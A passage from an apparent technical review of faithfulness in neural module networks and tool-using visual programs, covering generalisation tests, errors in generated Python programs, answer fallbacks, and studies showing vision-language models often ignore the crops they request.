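On CLOSURE, however, the same change made Vector-NMN worse on all seven templates. Accuracy fell from 91.5 to 70.3 per cent on simple "or" questions and from 86.3 to 65.8 on "and" questions. This was the only experiment in which dividing the encoder did not improve generalisation, and the only one in which the programs differed between training and testing. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more modules allow a greater variety of networks, so a network assembled for a new program may differ more from those in training, but they say this needs further study.

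These results separate two abilities that people often call generalisation. A network may learn to recognise a red cube after seeing only blue ones, but fail when a new program connects its modules differently. Faithfulness matters for both. A `filter[cube]` module that relies on colour will fail on a red cube in any program, while a `union` module that relies on how an earlier module found its objects will fail only in some programs.

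*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about language models. In its theory, a model can have learned the right modules and still fail when a new prompt connects them through an interface that training did not cover. When the researchers withheld skills from training and then restored them one at a time, the model still needed examples that combined them to solve deeper problems. A failure on new programs may therefore mean that a module can't handle an unfamiliar kind of input from another module, even though each module works in familiar programs. This explanation fits less well for a network like Visual-NMN, whose modules all pass one probability per box.

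### Direct comparisons on photographs and passages

Two groups tested generalisation on networks like those whose module outputs they had scored. Subramanian and colleagues trained three versions of Visual-NMN on some NLVR2 programs and tested them on others:

- Training used programs of length seven or less, and the test used longer ones.
- Training programs had at most one `filter`, and test programs had at least two.
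- No training program had both `filter` and `with-relation`, and every test program had both.

The generalisation tests compared Layer-count, Sum-count and the final network, which combined Graph-count with hidden words and labelled boxes. The more faithful networks did not generalise better, and Layer-count, the least faithful, tended to do best. The paper gives no figures for these tests, so the size and consistency of the differences are unclear.

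The same researchers got the opposite result on text. They trained Text-NMN on DROP questions that needed a maximum or a greater-than comparison, then tested it on questions that needed a minimum or a less-than comparison. The network had gold programs in both training and testing. It scored 32.3 F1 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

A calculation with `find-min-num` shows how an unfaithful `find` could cause such a failure. Suppose `find-min-num` works like `find-max-num`, but computes the probability that each number is the smallest of three random draws. In the passage with field goals of 49, 35 and 22 yards, a `find` that has learned to pick the longest kick might put 0.90 on the 49-yard kick and 0.05 on each of the others. If it does the same for a question about the shortest kick, `find-min-num` gives 49 yards a probability of 0.9³ = 0.73 and 22 yards only 1 − 0.95³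 = 0.14, so the network would answer 49. If `find` instead put 1/3 on each kick, 22 yards would get 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70, and the network would answer correctly.

Questions about the longest kick would not have revealed the problem, because both versions of `find` lead to the correct answer. The labels may have helped by making `find` return all the kicks, by helping the network link events to the right numbers, or both. Subramanian and colleagues don't report module scores for the two networks in this test, so readers can't tell how much each effect contributed.

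Gupta and colleagues tested whether their consistency term for paired questions helped with unseen program types. One test set has complex arithmetic questions, such as one asking for the difference between the highest and lowest amounts of arsenic in drinking water. The other has questions that filter events before choosing the largest or smallest, such as "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?" The table gives answer F1.

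| Network | Arithmetic, predicted programs | Arithmetic, gold programs | Filtering, predicted programs | Filtering, gold programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN, no modules | 44.1 | – | 59.3 | – |
| Plain Text-NMN | 29.5 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| With consistency term | 47.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 71.5 |

With gold programs, the consistency term raised F1 on questions with new types of program by 12.6 points for arithmetic and 11.8 for filtering. On validation questions with familiar types of program, it raised F1 by only 2.9 and 0.5 points. One would expect this difference if the term stopped `find` from doing the work of later modules, since that kind of error often does no harm until the program changes.

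The test sets are small, however. Gupta and colleagues report that the consistency network's lead over MTMSN is significant with gold programs (p = 0.05) but could easily be due to chance with predicted ones (p = 0.5). Using gold programs also gives the module network an advantage, because MTMSN cannot use them. The comparison between the two versions of Text-NMN is fairer, but their significance test doesn't cover it.

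### Possible reasons for the conflict

Nobody has tested why faithfulness seemed to help on passages but not on photographs. The best Visual-NMN may still not have been faithful enough, with an overall F1 of 0.47 out of a possible 0.89. Low faithfulness can't be the whole explanation, though, since Text-NMN's modules were also far from perfect and still benefited from output labels. Errors can also build up in a network that depends on its steps. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seven steps of a program would be right 70 per cent of the time, and all 14 steps of a longer one 49 per cent. A network that skips steps avoids this, so the test with longer programs may have favoured Layer-count.

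The choice of test questions may matter more. Switching from maximum to minimum makes behaviour of `find` that was harmless in training produce a wrong answer, but adding another `filter` doesn't necessarily do so. If `find[dogs]` in Visual-NMN already returns only the black dogs because its input reflects the whole sentence, it may also return only the small black dogs when the sentence mentions both properties. The module would then be unfaithful in both training and testing, but the answer could be right both times.

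Low-quality programs could also have put the more faithful networks at a disadvantage. Subramanian and colleagues' example of a needlessly complicated program, the one for the brown dog with its tongue out, has nine modules, three uses of `filter`, and a `with-relation`. Those counts would put it on the test side of all three NLVR2 splits. If such programs are more common among the long and complex ones, the splits moved many of the worst programs into the test sets. This would reduce the accuracy of a network that follows its program closely more than that of one that relies on the sentence and the image.

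Layer-count may not rely much on its program to answer questions. Its accuracy on ordinary NLVR2 questions was within half a point of that of LXMERT, which uses no program, and its `count` module can use box features that already reflect the whole sentence. An experimenter could check this by giving Layer-count the programs of other sentences while leaving the sentence and the images unchanged. If its accuracy hardly fell, its good results on new programs would be weak evidence of how well its modules recombine.

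## Whether pretrained tools and generated programs remove the problem

Since 2023, several systems have avoided training modules together on answers. Instead, a language model writes a program that calls ready-made vision models and ordinary Python functions. In *ViperGPT* (2023), Codex, a language model trained on code, combines supplied functions such as `find` and `compute_depth` into a Python program for each question. VisProg (2023) uses a more restricted format with one module call per line. *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both as inspired by module networks and presents a successor, VLAgent, which also checks and repairs the program before running it.

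### The black-dogs question in Python

Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, use a version of ViperGPT's functions. With these, a program for "Are all the dogs black?" could be

```
def execute_command(image):
    image_patch = ImagePatch(image)
    dogs = image_patch.find("dog")
    black = [d for d in dogs if d.verify_property("dog", "black")]
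    return bool_to_yesno(len(black) == len(dogs))
```

On the picture with a black dog, a brown dog, a black cat and a red sofa, it should run as follows.

| Step | What runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `find("dog")` | Object detector | Crops of the black dog and the brown dog |
| `verify_property("dog", "black")` on each crop | Another pretrained model | True for the black dog, False for the brown dog |
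| `len(black) == len(dogs)` | Python | 1 == 2, so False |
| `bool_to_yesno` | Python | "no" |

Using pretrained tools in generated programs removes the main causes of unfaithful modules in trained networks. The detector receives the picture and the word "dog" but not the rest of the sentence, so a mention of "black" elsewhere in the sentence can't make it return only the black dogs. It was not trained together with `verify_property`, so the two can't have learned to swap tasks. `len` has no access to the image and can only count the items in the list it receives. The language model might still merge two steps by writing `find("black dog")`, but the merge would be visible in the program.

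These advantages follow from how the system is built, so they don't need to be measured. But they don't ensure that the program is right, that the detector finds the dogs, or that the answer comes from the program.

### Errors that a reader can locate

*ViperGPT* presents its programs as interpretable because every step is an explicit function call whose result a person can inspect. Xu and colleagues give an example that supports this. For the question "Do both the people have the same gender", GPT-3.5 wrote a six-line program meant to locate the people, crop each one, query each person's gender and compare the answers. But the program cropped only the box with the highest confidence, so it queried the same girl's gender twice and gave the wrong answer. VLAgent's checker replaced the single crop with one for each person. In a network with learned modules, the same wrong answer could have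 come from any of several modules, and reading the program would not have shown which.

*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) automates this kind of diagnosis. It runs each program, records the intermediate values, and checks the logic separately from what the tools recognised. It uses hand-written test cases for operations such as "and", "or" and "not". A wrong value from a correct line of code can then be attributed to the tool instead of the program.

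Tool errors are still common. In *ToolVQA* (2025), a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters made 4,311 tool calls, and 617 of them (14 per cent) ended in an error. Xu and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed tool for each step can be no better than its weakest tool. As in Visual-NMN, the black-dogs program wrongly answers "yes" if the detector misses the brown dog. It also does so if the detector misses both dogs, because it then compares zero with zero. A person can see what went wrong by looking at the crops.

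### Right answers from wrong programs

The gender program would have given the right answer if both people had been girls. To examine how often this kind of luck occurs, Panagopoulou and colleagues had human graders read 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. CodeLlama-7B, a small open language model, had written the programs.

Their figures are inconsistent. In the abstract, they report that 33 per cent of programs were incorrect. In the introduction, they write that only 33 per cent were *correct*, and that 70 per cent of the incorrect programs, or 23 per cent of the total, would need significant rewriting. The 23 per cent figure works only if 33 per cent were incorrect, since 0.70 × 0.33 = 0.23. In a later section, they report that 77 per cent of 100 such programs were fully correct.

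The grading scheme is in the supplement to the conference version, *ViUniT* (2025). Two programmers graded each program from 0 (correct) to 3 (irrelevant to the question), and a program with an average grade of 1 or less counted as fully correct. The 77 per cent therefore includes flawed programs, because a grade of 1 meant that the code answered the question with "some issues". Another 14 per cent had an average grade of 2 or more, meaning that the code did not answer the question correctly. Between a seventh and a third of the right answers came from wrong programs, depending on the standard. The graders also agreed poorly on the four-point scale, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

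These figures are for a weak program generator, whose programs answered only 36 per cent of the GQA questions correctly. Newer language models probably write better code, but the questions are also part of the problem, because many need only a yes or a no and a bad program often gets those right by chance.

Panagopoulou and colleagues propose testing each program on additional images. A language model uses only the question to write short image descriptions, each paired with its expected answer, and an image generator produces an image from each description. The system runs several candidate programs on these images and keeps the one that answers the most correctly. For "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?", the supplement shows three candidates and five test images, three of which should give "yes".

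| Candidate | Method | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for a "plastic table" | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | Looks for "plastic" or a "table", and accepts either | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | Looks for tables, then checks for a plastic table | 5 of 5 |

Candidate 2 is wrong, and the tests reject it. Candidate 1 is logically sound but answered "yes" to all five pictures, so either the detector accepted tables of other materials or the generated pictures didn't match their descriptions. The tests therefore assess a program together with its tools. Candidate 3 passed every test despite a mistake in its code. It goes through the tables one by one, but each time it checks the whole image for plastic instead of just the table. The output of `find` therefore affects the answer only through whether it is empty. Someone who skimmed the program would think it checked each table.

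With five candidates and five tests, 86 per cent of the programs that gave right answers were fully correct, up from 77 per cent. In samples of 100, that difference could be due to chance. The fall in clearly incorrect programs, from 14 to 5 per cent, is slightly better evidence of an improvement. The tests are also imperfect, because human judges found the expected answer to be right for only 75 per cent of the generated pictures.

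Training the language model that writes the programs can bring back the problem of answer supervision. Rewarding it whenever its program gives the right answer also rewards programs that are right by accident, as Panagopoulou and colleagues point out. When they instead rewarded programs for passing the generated tests, accuracy was 1.3 points higher on average, although this training used no correct answers from the datasets.

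*VisualCoding* (2026) repeatedly runs and revises a program on labelled examples, then learns a rule for when to trust it. The rule accepts as many training examples as possible while keeping the program's accuracy on those examples above a set minimum. To check whether the rule depends too heavily on particular tasks, the method refits it with one task left out at a time. The procedure should exclude many programs that succeed by luck, but the evidence for each program is still whether its answers are right.

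### Answers that bypass the steps

Most of these systems include a general question-answering model as one of their tools, which can make the other tools unnecessary. Panagopoulou and colleagues call theirs `simple_query`. According to its description, the program writer should use it only for basic perception, but the program `simple_query("Are all the dogs black?")` would run just as well as the longer one. It resembles the `extract-answer` module of Text-NMN, except that no training changes the other tools because of it.

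On NLVR2, the dataset where Subramanian and colleagues scored Visual-NMN's modules, the newer systems hardly break the task down at all. VLAgent uses only three modules there: `VQA`, which answers any question about an image, `EVAL`, which evaluates a Python expression, and `RESULT`. The prompt for NLVR2 in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* forbids all others. The black-dogs program might then be

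```
ANSWER0=VQA(image=IMAGE,question="How many dogs are there?")
ANSWER1=VQA(image=IMAGE,question="How many black dogs are there?")
ANSWER2=EVAL(expr="ANSWER0 == ANSWER1")
FINAL_RESULT=RESULT(var=ANSWER2)
```

Each `VQA` call finds, filters and counts objects in a single step and returns only a number. An annotator could check the number but has no boxes to compare with the dogs in the picture. The program shows how the system compared the counts but not how it obtained them.

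The bypass can also be hidden inside a tool. VLAgent's `CROP` module cuts out the first box in a list, but returns the original image if the list is empty. Suppose a program locates a dog, crops the image to it and asks for its colour. If the detector finds no dog, the question-answering model receives the whole picture and may well still answer correctly. The program is the same whether or not detection succeeds, so the failure can be noticed only by inspecting the intermediate image.

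When a program crashes, many systems put the original question to a model that answers it directly, so the answer doesn't come from the program. The *ViUniT* supplement describes reporting accuracy with such a fallback as common. For CodeLlama-7B, the fallback raised average accuracy over three datasets from 35.1 to 48.3 per cent, so more than a quarter of the right answers came from outside the program. Choosing programs by their test results, without any fallback, gave 48.7 per cent. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many of their answers come from a program.

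VLAgent has an output verifier that compares the program's result with those of other methods, including an ensemble of models and an analysis of captions, and returns the answer with the highest confidence. This may well correct mistakes, but when the verifier replaces the program's answer, the displayed steps no longer lead to the answer the user receives.

### Models that write the answer themselves

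In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a vision-language model calls tools while it reasons and then writes the answer itself. Unlike a Python program, which has to use the value it is given, the model can disregard a tool's output. Sometimes it should, as *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025) reports that its model had to correct erroneous tool outputs in some cases to reach the right answer.

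Models also disregard correct outputs. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures from which an essential part of an object has been removed. The models must say whether that part is visible. Ten models were given a simulated detection result that was always right. When they received it before their first answer, they correctly reported the part as not visible in 57.6 to 72.9 per cent of cases. When they received it after their first answer and then answered again, eight of the ten still scored below 75 per cent. A line of Python that checked whether the detector had found the part would have been right every time. But the models couldn't know that this detector was perfect, and some distrust of a real one would be reasonable.

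Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models that can zoom in on part of an image. They replaced every crop a model requested with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, and how often models given random crops reached their limit on tool calls.

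| Model | No tools, % | Real crops, % | Random crops, % | Reached limit, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

What the crops showed made almost no difference for DeepEyes and Thyme, and the result was similar on four other sets of questions. The zooming in their output should therefore not be taken as the basis of the answer. Pixel Reasoner lost little on V* but 15.1 points on another set, so how much a model uses its tools depends on the questions.

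The large drops of the other three models are harder to interpret. If random crops only withheld useful information, accuracy should have fallen to about the level without tools, which is above 80 per cent. It fell much further because these models often detected that the crop didn't match their request and kept requesting new ones until they had no calls left. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that forced the models to answer when they reached the call limit. Accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below the level with real crops. These models do respond to what the tool returns, but the size of the drop overstates how much their usual answers depend on it.

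A finer test avoids this complication by changing one crop at a time. Wang and colleagues keep everything the model has written up to a tool call, insert either the real crop or a random one, and immediately read off the probabilities of the answer options. Let g be the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong one. The contribution of the crop's content is

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

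VEG stands for visual evidence gain. For DeepEyes, a real crop raised g by 0.412 on average and a random crop raised it by 0.359, so 87 per cent of the effect came from making a call, whatever the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the effect came from the crop's content. Even so, 56 per cent of that model's calls changed almost nothing, largely because its confidence in the correct answer was often already near the maximum before it zoomed in.

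Wang and colleagues also sorted whole runs by whether the model needed the tool, used what it returned, and stopped in time. On V*, the share that met all three conditions was 7.9 per cent for DeepEyes, 20.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.0 for Mini-o3. These runs accounted for most of the accuracy that tools added. The study covers only zooming in open models, so the results may not hold for detectors, text readers or the strongest commercial systems.

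Evaluating only the crops gives a more favourable picture. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether any of a model's crops contained an object that the question asked about. On V*, at least one crop did for 57 per cent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 per cent of Pixel Reasoner's. Yet DeepEyes answered just as well with random crops, so many of its crops showed the right object without contributing to the answer. Similarly, a `find` module's output can match the annotators' labels while a later module reads the answer directly from the image.

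Both groups suspect that training is the cause. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives the same reward whether or not a run used its crop. Wang and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis, because confirming it would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards. Hou and colleagues added a reward for crops that contain useful evidence and report that faithful tool use, as they measure it, rose substantially with no loss of accuracy. This resembles output supervision in a module network, with a judging model replacing the annotator. The judge receives only the question and the tool's output, so the reward can teach a model to zoom in on the right place but doesn't directly teach it to use what it finds there.

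Two newer methods come closer to rewarding a model for using a tool's result. *ToolVision* (2026) scores a result by how much easier it makes the question for models of several sizes, on the grounds that a result helps only if the model can use it. *R²* (2026) takes the reasoning a model wrote after a tool call and compares its probability given the actual result with its probability given a substitute. If the probability hardly changes, the model would probably have written the same thing whatever the tool had returned.
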